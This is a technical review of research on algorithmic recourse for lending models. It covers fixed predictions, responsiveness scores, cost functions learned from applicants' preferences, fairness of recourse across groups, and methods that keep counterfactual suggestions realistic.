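To build the reachable set, a solver finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting row to the list, excludes that change and repeats until no permitted changes remain. The number of rows grows very quickly with the number of features, so Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups so that no rule links features in different groups. With three such groups of ten options each, the solver finds 30 partial rows instead of 1,000 full ones, although the model may still have to make predictions for all 1,000 combinations. The reachable sets can be reused for any number of models, because the rules don't depend on the model.

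One can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without checking the model's individual predictions. Suppose the applicant's reachable set contains 5% of the people in the data who repaid their loans, and the model wrongly rejects only 4% of those who repaid. The model must then approve at least one person in the reachable set, so the applicant has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues tested the method on HELOC, a dataset of 5,842 applicants for credit secured on their homes. Of the people a logistic regression model turned down, 22.2% had a fixed prediction and 77.8% had recourse. They then ran a version of Ustun and colleagues' programme that could only enforce rules about single features. With immutable and whole-number rules and limits on each feature's range, it found a change for 99.9% of the people turned down. Adding one-directional rules reduced this to 85.9%, still above the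 true 77.8%. The changes given to 41.1% of the people turned down broke one of the rules connecting several features.

DiCE, the method that searches for several varied counterfactuals at once, had similar trouble. For an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, it suggested impossible changes to 42.1% of the people turned down. It found no counterfactual for another 42.7%, though about half of those people did have recourse. The impossible suggestions are more dangerous because a lender could easily pass them on. About 27% of people received a suggestion that changed five or more features, and nobody could reliably spot a broken rule in such a suggestion by eye.

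### How an accurate model can shut out a whole group

Even a well-built model can make predictions that people cannot change. Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of 160 people and two yes-or-no features. The most accurate model predicts the more common outcome for each combination of features.

| Aged 60 or over | Savings of at least $60,000 | Did not repay | Repaid | Prediction |
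|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Refuse |

The model is right about 120 of the 160 people, or 75%. The 50 younger people with low savings can get approved by saving more. The 70 people aged 60 or over can't get approved, because they can change their savings but not their age. Twenty of them would have repaid. Approving the older people with high savings would give this group a way to get a loan, but it would cut the model's accuracy to 62.5%.

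Kothari and colleagues point out that real lenders only learn whether someone repays if they lend to them, so people turned down by fixed predictions have no chance to show that the model is wrong about them. Retraining on the lender's own records might not correct the mistake, because those records don't show whether the people turned down would have repaid.

Some predictions should be impossible for people to change. For example, an online platform doesn't want spammers to get past its filter by editing their profiles, and the same test can check whether they can.

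### Scoring one feature at a time

A person who has recourse still needs to know which features to work on. Cheon and colleagues define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approve | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

The set Aⱼ(x) contains the permitted changes to feature j, along with any side effects on linked features. In the paper's small example, a 24-year-old applicant has three open loans and no guarantor. Age cannot change, the number of loans can only fall, and the applicant can add a guarantor.

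| Change | Open loans | Guarantor | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | Refuse |
| Close one loan | 2 | No | Approve |
| Close two loans | 1 | No | Refuse |
| Close all three loans | 0 | No | Approve |
| Add a guarantor | 3 | Yes | Approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans flip the prediction, so loans score 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature also flips it, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. If every feature scores 0, either the prediction cannot be changed or the person has to change at least two features together.

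The score estimates how likely a person is to succeed if they pick a value at random, so it suits a letter that names features without giving target values. But people don't pick values at random. In one of Cheon and colleagues' datasets, permitted monthly income goes up to about 3 million. If every value in that range counts equally, the score for income mostly reflects raises that nobody will get. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by difficulty when someone can supply the weights.

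### The lending study

Cheon and colleagues then measured how many of the people a model turns down have recourse, and tested whether the usual explanations would help them find it. They used HELOC, the German data and Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 120,268 borrowers, and trained three kinds of model on each. They converted the features to yes-or-no or whole-number values so they could check every reachable point. The last three columns of the table give shares of the people turned down.

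| Data and model | Turned down | No recourse | One change is enough | Two or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 56.1% | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| HELOC, random forest | 58.3% | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 57.0% | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| German, logistic regression | 22.9% | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
| German, random forest | 17.5% | 28.6% | 48.0% | 23.4% |
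| German, XGBoost | 22.0% | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 24.6% | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 24.7% | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 24.8% | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

No kind of model consistently leaves the fewest applicants with fixed predictions. Random forests left the most people with them in the German data and almost nobody in Give Me Some Credit. Results can also vary widely for the same kind of model on the same data. Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model for HELOC gave fixed predictions to 22.3% of the people it turned down, compared with 53.1% here, although the two models ranked applicants about equally well on test data. The share of fixed predictions therefore has to be measured for each fitted model. Kothari and colleagues suggest that a lender choosing among models of similar accuracy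 pick the one that gives the fewest people fixed predictions.

Next, Cheon and colleagues produced the kind of explanation that US lenders often send, a list of up to four features that counted most against the person. They chose the features with the attribution methods SHAP and LIME, then checked whether any listed feature was responsive, meaning that changing it alone could get the person approved. They also tried versions of both methods restricted to features people can change. The table shows how often no listed feature was responsive under logistic regression.

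| Data | SHAP | LIME | SHAP, changeable features only | LIME, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| German | 100% | 91.7% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 56.0% |

These figures partly reflect the models rather than the explanations. In HELOC, 59% of the people turned down couldn't succeed by changing any single feature, so even a perfect list would count as a failure for them. The measure also counts a list as a failure if changing two of its features together would have worked. It is fairer to look only at the 41% for whom one change was enough. Even among them, SHAP listed a responsive feature for only about 55%, and LIME for only about 18%.

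Leaving out unchangeable features helped only a little on the HELOC dataset, because changing a feature that is changeable in general may still not change a particular person's prediction. One SHAP explanation of a fixed prediction listed two features that seem changeable, the average age of the person's accounts and their use of revolving credit, although no change to them could have led to approval.

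Lists built from responsiveness scores contain only responsive features. With logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, 41% of the people turned down would get such a list, averaging 2.3 features. The other 59% would get no list, which at least avoids misleading them. Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders tell people when no single change would be enough and they need several. They also propose that lenders report predictions that cannot be changed to developers or regulators.

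### When less income is the answer

Naming a responsive feature may not be enough if the letter doesn't say which way to move it, or how far. Cheon and colleagues studied this using a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept income and utilisation continuous. They trained an XGBoost model and tested 500 random values of each changeable feature for each of the 23,459 people it turned down.

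One applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that would have got them approved was a drop of 581 or more. A refusal letter that named income as a reason would almost certainly have led them to try to earn more. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at any utilisation below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting it to 66% would have got them the loan, but cutting it further to 55% would not.

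Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations listed even one feature that was responsive, kept working past some threshold and had to change in the direction people would expect. None consisted entirely of such features. Developers can prevent these reversals by using a linear model or another model whose output can only move in one direction as a feature increases. Otherwise, the letter has to give the range of values that would work.

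### Continuous features and people who aren't in the data

A feature like income has too many possible values to list, so complete reachable sets only exist for features with a limited number of values. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) instead samples reachable points at random. If the model rejects every point in a sample of at least 299, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of reachable points lead to approval. The general requirement is n > log α / log(1 − τ), with τ = 0.01 and α = 0.05 here. This method works for any model, but it is weaker than a proof because the sample could miss a narrow range of successful values, like the one between 65.1% and 67.7%.

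Checking everyone in a dataset can also miss fixed predictions for people who apply later. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) search for regions where a linear model gives everyone a fixed prediction. Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. To prove that nobody in a box has recourse, their solver tries to combine the rules for allowed changes and the condition for approval into a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

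Researchers divided the HELOC dataset into 155 groups by characteristics that people can't change. A check of the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but the true figure was 54.2%. The difference may overstate the practical problem, since the method considers any combination of values within the limits, and some may match no real person. Still, a lender that checks only past applicants can't promise recourse to new ones.

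The method needs no personal data, so outsiders can use it on any linear scoring system with published rules. Lawless and colleagues tried it on Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool, which uses 37 features and classes an offender as low-risk if they score under 5 points. They held age and gender fixed and allowed every part of the criminal record to change. Two groups, including men aged 21 to 25, could never count as low-risk, whatever their record.

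### Who should set the limits

Almost all of these results use only rules that apply to everyone, such as age never falling. Individuals face further limits. For example, one applicant can't work longer hours because she looks after a parent, and another can't find a guarantor. Every extra limit shrinks the reachable set, so anyone without recourse under the shared rules still has none, and some people who appear to have recourse may not have it in practice. Cheon and colleagues therefore call their figures best-case estimates. In HELOC, at least 22.2% of the people the logistic regression model turned down had no recourse, and the true figure could be much higher. For the same reason, Kothari and colleagues say that an audit with shared rules can show that a model leaves people without recourse but can't rule it out.

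A lender that writes the rules for its own audit has an incentive to treat as much as possible as changeable, because the audit will then find fewer fixed predictions. One protection is to state the rules in ordinary language, so that people without technical training can challenge them. If people disagree about the rules, Kothari and colleagues suggest rerunning the audit with only those that everyone accepts. Any prediction that is still fixed will be fixed whichever of the disputed rules are correct. *Responsiveness Verification* adds a way to identify which rule keeps a prediction fixed, by relaxing one rule at a time and measuring how many more of the reachable points lead to approval.

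That is enough for an audit, but advice to a particular applicant has to reflect what she can do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking her before the search begins. She would first mark the features she can't change, which become hard limits. She could then rank or score the others by difficulty, and the search would use her answers to adjust its penalty for changing each one. Other methods show people suggestions first and revise them after feedback, so the first suggestions may be impossible to follow.

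Budde and colleagues found that hard limits can make a search substantially less likely to find a change that works and looks realistic, though some of the lost changes are ones the person couldn't have made anyway. Difficulty scores had a smaller effect on this, but they didn't stop the search from recommending changes to the features people least wanted to change. Limits set for each person also revealed differences between social groups in how much effort the advice required and how realistic it was. An audit that assumes everyone can make the same changes would miss these differences.

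Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, because a false answer only gets them worse advice. That is plausible if the answers are used only in the search. But an applicant who tells a lender that she can't increase her income also reveals something about her ability to repay, and she may reasonably worry about how the lender will use it. She should have the final say on her own limits, but the lender would need to keep her answers out of the credit decision.

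## What a change costs, and for whom

After ruling out the changes an applicant can't make, a search has to rank the ones she can. It does this with a cost function, a formula used as a proxy for the effort a change would take. Most methods use a distance, such as the MAD distance, which compares only two rows of data. A raise of $1,600 a month is therefore the same distance for someone about to be promoted as for someone who looks after a parent and already works every hour she can. Distance also ignores direction, so losing $1,600 a month is assigned the same cost as gaining it.

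### Counting percentiles

Ustun and colleagues measure a change by how far it moves a person up or down the population. Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is v or lower. One of their cost functions takes the largest shift in any single feature:

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

The other adds up the shifts on a log scale, which makes each step harder the higher the person already is:

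cost = Σⱼ log[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ))]

Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. The published formula inverts these fractions, which would give every increase a negative cost. For a feature the applicant has to lower, such as utilisation, the percentiles must run from the highest value to the lowest.

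The table applies both formulas to three ways of raising her score from −1.6 to 0, using invented percentiles.

| Route | Income percentile | Utilisation percentile | Largest shift | Total log shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $1,600 more | 30 → 60 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Cut utilisation to 0.50 | 30 | 10 → 45 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Earn $600 more and cut utilisation to 0.65 | 30 → 42 | 10 → 35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

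The mixed route ranks better by the largest shift, because the raise adds nothing to that measure if utilisation moves further. Changing utilisation alone ranks better by the total log shift. Ustun and colleagues used the largest shift in their credit audits, and propose the total log shift for choosing which changes to suggest.

Unlike raw distance, percentiles don't depend on the units of measurement. But they only show how a person compares with others, and don't measure how hard it would be for that person to change position. Unless an expert supplies weights, both formulas also treat a 10-percentile shift in income as equal in difficulty to the same shift in utilisation.

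### Learning costs from choices

Few people could say how many times harder it is to raise their income than to move house, but most could say which is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, turn such answers into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature a score β for how easy it is to change. The probability that someone calls feature 1 easier than feature 2 is

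exp(β₁) / (exp(β₁) + exp(β₂))

and the cost of changing a feature is −β. If an applicant calls utilisation easier than income three times out of four, its β must be higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

Ranking features by how easy they are to change would not be enough to compare plans that change several of them. Rawal and Lakkaraju show this with loan amount, address, income and age, ordered from easiest to hardest. One plan changes the amount and age, and another changes address and income. To compare the plans, they pair each feature in the first with each feature in the second and average the four probabilities that the first plan's feature is easier to change. If the values of exp(β) are 10, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order as the features, the first plan has a 55% chance of being the easier one. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 1, its chance is 32%, although the ranking is the same.

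Their earlier *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) used comparisons made by experts. In the newer method, the people affected compare whole plans, which avoids silly questions such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. The method recovered the hidden costs in simulations with up to 20 features, but no real people took part. It also gives each feature a single cost, so a $100 raise has the same cost as a $2,000 raise. One could multiply the cost by the size of the change, but the model determines only the differences between features' scores, so someone would first have to choose a zero point.

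### Asking the person

Other methods let people state their preferences directly. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, 2023) presents UP-AR, which lets a person divide the total cost between continuous features, set limits on any feature, and rank the categorical ones. It moves the person's row towards approval in small random steps, favouring low-cost steps and features the person prefers. If it then makes a big change, such as adding a guarantor, it undoes any earlier steps that are no longer necessary.

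Their example has three people with the same loan application and different preferences. Ustun and colleagues' method gives all three the same advice.

| | Preference | Loan duration (months) | Loan amount | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | | 30 | $8,072 | No |
| Ustun and colleagues' method | Not used | 25 | $5,669 | Yes |
| Alice | 80% of cost on duration, guarantor acceptable | 20 | $7,372 | Yes |
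| Bob | 80% of cost on duration, no guarantor | 10 | $6,472 | No |
| Chris | 80% of cost on amount, guarantor acceptable | 27 | $5,272 | Yes |

Yetukuri and colleagues asked 40 students and employees what they would want from a bank that had refused them a loan. Sixty per cent chose to give preference scores, and 30% to receive several lists of suggestions. It's less clear that people could give useful scores, since "80% of the cost" means 80% of a total log-percentile shift.

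GAM Coach, from Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), takes simpler input. The user rates each feature from "very easy" to "very hard" to change, and the program multiplies that feature's distance by a number from 0.1 to 10. Marking a feature as impossible to change removes it from the search. Users can also set acceptable ranges and a maximum number of changes, look at five plans, and adjust their answers. In a study with 41 crowdworkers, participants preferred personalised plans to generic ones, though they were judging plans for made-up loan applications rather than their own.

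Preferences about features can mislead when a person doesn't know what the model requires. *HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who would rather raise her income than her credit score. Following this preference literally might mean raising her income from 100 to 150. If she saw that an income of 110 and a slightly higher credit score would also work, she might well prefer that. HARE therefore has people choose between pairs of complete counterfactuals, and generates new ones around the winner. The default limit is 30 questions, and more than that brought little improvement. The answers came from a simulation in which each "person" had a hidden ideal counterfactual, so the tests don't show whether real applicants would answer 30 questions consistently.

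De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) proposed PEAR, which learns each person's costs through interaction. They point out that if a method assumes the same costs for everyone, some people will get plans that are unfairly costly for them. *Personalized Causal Recourse* (Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici, 2026) continues work on this kind of method.

### What people choose

If distance measured effort, people should prefer closer counterfactuals. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. The participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted details of their own education, job and experience. Two weeks later, each received a refusal and five suggested profiles, taken from 4,057 real ones. One suggestion changed the fewest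 features, one had the smallest total distance, and three were random.

Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each suggestion reasonably explained the refusal and whether they would act on it. After removing suggestions that changed something a participant considered unchangeable, the researchers had 1,738 sets of ratings.

Neither the number of changes nor the total distance had a detectable effect on whether people accepted a suggestion as an explanation. Some people doubted that small differences could have led to a refusal. One person, told that a university degree instead of a junior college one would have been enough, wrote "That's it?" Another gave the top rating to a suggestion that included going from ordinary employee to company president. Distance did affect willingness to act, which was highest for the smallest changes, fell at first as distance grew, and then levelled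 off.

The result about acceptance is weaker than it looks, because the lender actually refused any loan above a quarter of annual income, and the researchers deliberately left income out of the suggestions. A participant who doubted that two more hours of teleworking would have got them the loan was right. The result about action is more useful, although it covers only what people said they would do.

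In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) first ran a pilot in which 20 crowdworkers each made 20 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. One option in each pair was closer by ordinary distance. The other was closer when each feature's distance was multiplied by a difficulty weight that the researchers had set. Participants chose the option closer by weighted distance only 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also disagreed about which features were hard to change. One ranked education as the hardest, while another put it in the middle.

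In the main study, 41 participants each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between counterfactuals for 25 imaginary loan refusals, and the researchers used Rawal and Lakkaraju's method to learn each person's weights from those choices. In the second, participants made 15 choices between an option that was closer by ordinary distance and one that was closer by their own weights. They chose the one that fitted their weights 80.2% of the time. This is the study's best evidence for personal costs, because participants chose directly between the two measures and the weights came from earlier choices.

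In the second interview, the interviewer also looked for personal limits. If a participant chose to raise their income from $5,000 to $5,500 a month, for example, the interviewer raised the target to $6,000, then $6,500 and so on, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant wouldn't consider an income increase above 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. Another refused any credit score target above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. Participants chose rounded targets about half the time, so rounding the numbers made no difference.

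Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model that first discards any option with a change beyond the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the lowest weighted distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, or 84.4%. This can't be fairly compared with the 64% for ordinary distance, which comes from different people choosing between different pairs. The 32 choices were also among the data that inspired the model, and with so few, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Both options were within the person's limits in all 32 cases, so these choices test only the weights.

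Personal limits could help explain why willingness to act levelled off in Tominaga and colleagues' study. Once a suggested change is bigger than someone would ever make, increasing it further makes little difference. Under a distance formula, by contrast, the cost keeps rising at the same rate.

### What personal limits do to a search

Budde and colleagues measured how much personal limits reduce a search's success, using loan data generated from a simplified model of German borrowers. Everyone could in principle change four features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration), but the researchers randomly restricted each person to fewer. They compared an exhaustive search, which accepts only realistic results, with a faster neural network that favours realistic results but doesn't require them. A result counts as realistic if it is at least as likely as the person's original row, according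 to a model of the data.

| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: advice works | Neural network: advice works | Neural network: result is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With only two changeable features, the neural network still finds a change for almost everyone, but more than half of these changes are unrealistic. The average cost of the changes found by exhaustive search rises only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of changeable features falls from four to one. But that average excludes the people who lost most, those for whom the search found no change.

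Asking people to rank the four features by difficulty hurt the results much less than letting them rule features out. The exhaustive search still found working advice for 95.9% of people, at an average cost of 0.072 when the penalty rose evenly with rank. The share of people it told to change one of their least-preferred features fell from 61.4% to 44.3%. The neural network cut that share from 85.2% to 2.9%, but its share of realistic results fell from 88.6% to 53.2%. If "hardest" means "impossible" for some people, a search that uses only rankings will still give many of them advice they can't follow.

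Budde and colleagues then added an invented race attribute that had no effect on anyone's finances or on the model's prediction. Each person could change two features. Most of the white group could change income and savings, while most of the non-white group could change only the loan's amount and duration. As a result, the changes recommended to the non-white group became more costly and less realistic. Women already faced higher costs than men in these data, and that gap widened when personal limits depended on income. The researchers simulated these limits, so the experiment shows that such gaps can arise but not how big they are among real applicants.

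### Equal approval rates, unequal recourse

Lenders often check for discrimination by comparing approval rates, but equal rates can hide very different prospects for the people refused. Suppose a lender uses the scoring rule from the earlier examples and approves six out of ten applicants in each of two groups. The refused applicants have these scores:

| | Scores of those refused | Average shortfall | Raise that would cover it | Cut in utilisation that would cover it |
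|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6 | 0.4 | $400 a month | 10 points |
| Group B | −1.0, −1.4, −1.8, −2.2 | 1.6 | $1,600 a month | 40 points |

Both groups have a 60% approval rate, but the average refused member of group B has four times as far to go.

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) define unfairness in recourse as the difference between two groups in their refused members' average distance from the decision boundary. For a linear model, a person's distance is the shortfall in their score divided by the length of the model's weight vector. They add a penalty for the difference during training to balance accuracy against equal recourse. This reduced the difference while keeping performance about the same.

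Like any comparison of averages, this one can give odd results. If the lender approved the two members of group B with scores of −1.0 and −1.4, group B's average shortfall would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. Measured unfairness would increase, although two people had gained a loan and nobody had lost one. A model could also close the gap by moving group A further from approval. Anyone using the measure should therefore also look at approval rates and at each group's distance separately.

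Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, replace distance with the lowest cost of actions that would get a person approved, taking into account the side effects of those actions. This requires a causal model of how the features influence each other. Their group test compares the average cost for refused members of each group. Their individual test checks whether recourse would have cost a particular person the same if they had belonged to the other group and everything that group membership influences had changed accordingly.

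The causal tests and Gupta's measure can disagree in either direction. For example, two applicants both have a score of −1.6 and can only raise it by earning more. The first is in group A, whose members tend to use extra pay to reduce their card balances, so each additional $1,000 a month also lowers utilisation by 15 percentage points. The first $1,000 raises this applicant's score by 1 point directly and 0.6 through utilisation, which is enough for approval. The second is in group B, whose members tend to spend extra pay on supporting relatives, so their utilisation doesn't change and they need $1,600. The two applicants are equal on Gupta's measure, but the causal cost is 60% higher for the second. If the second applicant had a score of −1.0 instead, both would need a $1,000 raise, so their causal costs would be equal even though their distances on Gupta's measure would differ.

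For the same reason, fair predictions don't guarantee fair recourse. A model can give someone the same prediction whichever group they belong to, even though the effects of their actions depend on the group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that help from society might then be a better remedy than changing the model. In the example, that could mean supporting the relatives who depend on group B's pay. Budde and colleagues also see promise in this approach, but warn that offering help would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits.

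### Equal distance and equal effort

Even a correct causal model doesn't measure how hard an action is. One person might raise their income by $1,000 by talking to their manager, while another might need a second job. If members of one group more often need the second job, that group bears a greater burden even when distances and causal costs are equal across groups.

Most personal cost functions can't be used to compare costs between people. In UP-AR, each person's shares add up to 100%. The Bradley-Terry model only determines how much harder one feature is to change than another for the same person. Someone who finds every change twice as exhausting as her neighbour does could give the same answers. GAM Coach's scale has a similar problem, because people may use "hard" and "easy" differently, and those used to hardship may describe a heavy burden as an ordinary one.

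Preferences like these can help in choosing between routes for one applicant, but comparing groups requires units that mean the same for everyone, such as hours, months or money spent. Neither Tominaga and colleagues nor Choudhury and colleagues collected such figures. A lender could start by recording how long refused applicants in each group take to meet the targets it gave them, and how many never do.

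## Keeping suggestions close to real people's data

A change can be small and satisfy every constraint, yet still produce a combination of values that no real person has. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, show this with artificial data that form three clusters and a rule that approves any point whose second feature is above 6. For points in the lower right cluster, both growing spheres and the method of Ustun and colleagues raise the second feature and leave the first alone. This is the smallest change that gets the points approved, but it moves them to the upper right corner, where there are no data.

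They also imagine a 22-year-old without a degree whom a lender has refused. One method suggests cutting card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600. Another suggests raising income from $2,500 to $10,000 a month and cutting the number of loans elsewhere from five to two. Both suggestions change two features and flip the prediction, but hardly anyone of that age and education earns $10,000 a month.

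Plausibility is how closely a changed row resembles data from real people. A person may be unable to reach an implausible target, and the model's approval of it is also less trustworthy because the model had few or no similar examples to learn from. Someone who did reach the target might get the loan and then default.

### The same mathematics as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the formulas behind such attacks with those behind counterfactuals. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises

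c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

where ℓ reaches zero once the prediction has flipped. This is Wachter's loss with a different way of measuring the miss. For a linear model and straight-line distance, Wachter's method, this attack and another called DeepFool can all be set to return the same row:

x′ = x + (m / ‖w‖²) w

Here w is the list of the model's weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and m is the shortfall in the score. In the loan example, the weights are 1, −4 and −0.5, so ‖w‖² is 17.25, and the shortfall is 1.6. Without any scaling, the formula has the applicant earn $93 more a month, cut her utilisation by 37 points and close a twentieth of a loan. It gives the same changes whether an attacker uses it to fool the model or a lender uses it to help the applicant.

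With nonlinear models, counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks can give different results, but the differences are usually small. On bail and census income data, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation between counterfactual methods and attacks of the same type was between 0.90 and 1.00. This also held for methods designed to keep rows realistic, so realism alone isn't enough to distinguish recourse advice from an attack.

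Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether lenders that give applicants counterfactuals are tricking their own models. The 2019 paper had argued that they aren't, because people have to make a real effort to change. This defence is weak, because getting a higher credit limit to lower utilisation also takes effort but leaves the applicant owing as much as before. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that generating counterfactuals and generating adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the changed features mean. That helps with tabular data, where someone can read "credit limit" and recognise that the change leaves the debt alone, but the search has no information about what the features mean.

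### Approvals that no real case supports

A model can also approve rows for no good reason, as when a random forest has a small pocket of approvals inside a region of refusals because of how its trees happen to overlap. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual in such a pocket unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the prediction stays the same along the whole path. In practice, they replace the path with a chain of points, each within a small distance ε of the next.

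One way to look for pockets around a person is to draw a ball that just reaches the nearest correctly classified example of the other class, fill it with random points, and group the points that get the other prediction into chains. If a chain doesn't connect to that nearest example, the search extends further out to find another real example it might connect to.

Laugel and colleagues found unjustified counterfactuals near 29% to 81% of the people or items they tested, depending on the dataset and model. Even in the worst case, a random forest trained on criminal recidivism data, an average of 27% of the counterfactuals in the neighbourhood were unjustified, so a search would often return a justified one. When they ran growing spheres only on cases where at least 25% of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, between 63% and 94% of its results were justified.

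Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because all the approved points lie on one side of a flat boundary and a straight line can join any two of them without crossing it. But a justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. The loan formula would approve someone with 40 open loans and an income of $1 million a month, and a chain of approved points connects that applicant to ordinary customers. Researchers therefore also measure how typical a counterfactual is.

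- The outlier ratio, from *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), takes the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly approved person and divides it by the distance from that person to their own nearest approved neighbour. A large ratio means that the counterfactual stands apart from the data.
- IM1 uses two autoencoders, networks that compress a row and rebuild it. One has learned from approved people and the other from refused people. IM1 is the first one's rebuilding error divided by the second's, so a score below 1 means that the row looks more like an approved person's.
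- For categories, Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each answer appears among the counterfactuals and among people with the desired outcome. It is 0 if the proportions match.

### A path through real records

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, avoid invented rows altogether by suggesting only records that are already in the data. They also require a path of similar records leading to the suggestion. Their method works as follows:

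1. Treat each record as a point, and connect two points if they are close enough and the user's conditions allow the move. A condition might forbid moves between records of different sexes.
2. Give each connection a weight, w = −log p(midpoint) × distance, where p is the estimated density of the data halfway along. The thinner the data, the more each unit of distance counts.
3. Mark as targets the records that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough area.
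4. Find the target with the lowest total weight, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

Suppose the loan applicant could either earn $1,600 more, a distance of 1.6, or cut her utilisation to 70% and then 50%, two steps of 1 each. Few customers combine a higher income with 90% utilisation, so the density halfway along the first route is 0.01, compared with 0.1 on each step of the second. Multiplying distance by the negative natural log of density gives 1.6 × 4.6 = 7.4 for the first route and 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 for the second. FACE would choose the second route even though it is longer, provided the lender has customers at the end of each step.

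This method has other drawbacks besides the extra distance. It suggests another customer's complete record, which may differ from the applicant's in every feature that the conditions allow to change. It also discloses that customer's record to the applicant.

People with unusual records may get no suggestion. When Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data with strict limits on which points to connect, it found no path. Somewhat looser limits gave a good counterfactual, but very loose limits gave a bad one because the path could cross regions with no data. For someone far from other customers, the only possible results may be no path or one that crosses such a region. Sampling makes this worse by leaving fewer records to connect. A common implementation stores an entry for every pair of records, or 10 billion entries for 100,000 customers, so the experiments in *Personalized Algorithmic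 Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a fraction of the data.

Later versions change how the path is built or scored. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) starts from a known counterfactual and builds a graph only between that counterfactual and the person. The method can require enough density at every point along a step, or only on average, which lets a step cross a region with little data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up how unlikely the data are along the whole path, instead of checking midpoints.

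### Searching a compressed version of the data

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a row into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a row. A decoder trained on real rows tends to produce similar ones, so a search that changes the code instead of the row should stay near real data.

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduces REVISE, a method that encodes the person's row and then adjusts the code by gradient descent. Each small step brings the decoded row closer to approval without moving it too far from the original, and the search stops when the prediction flips.

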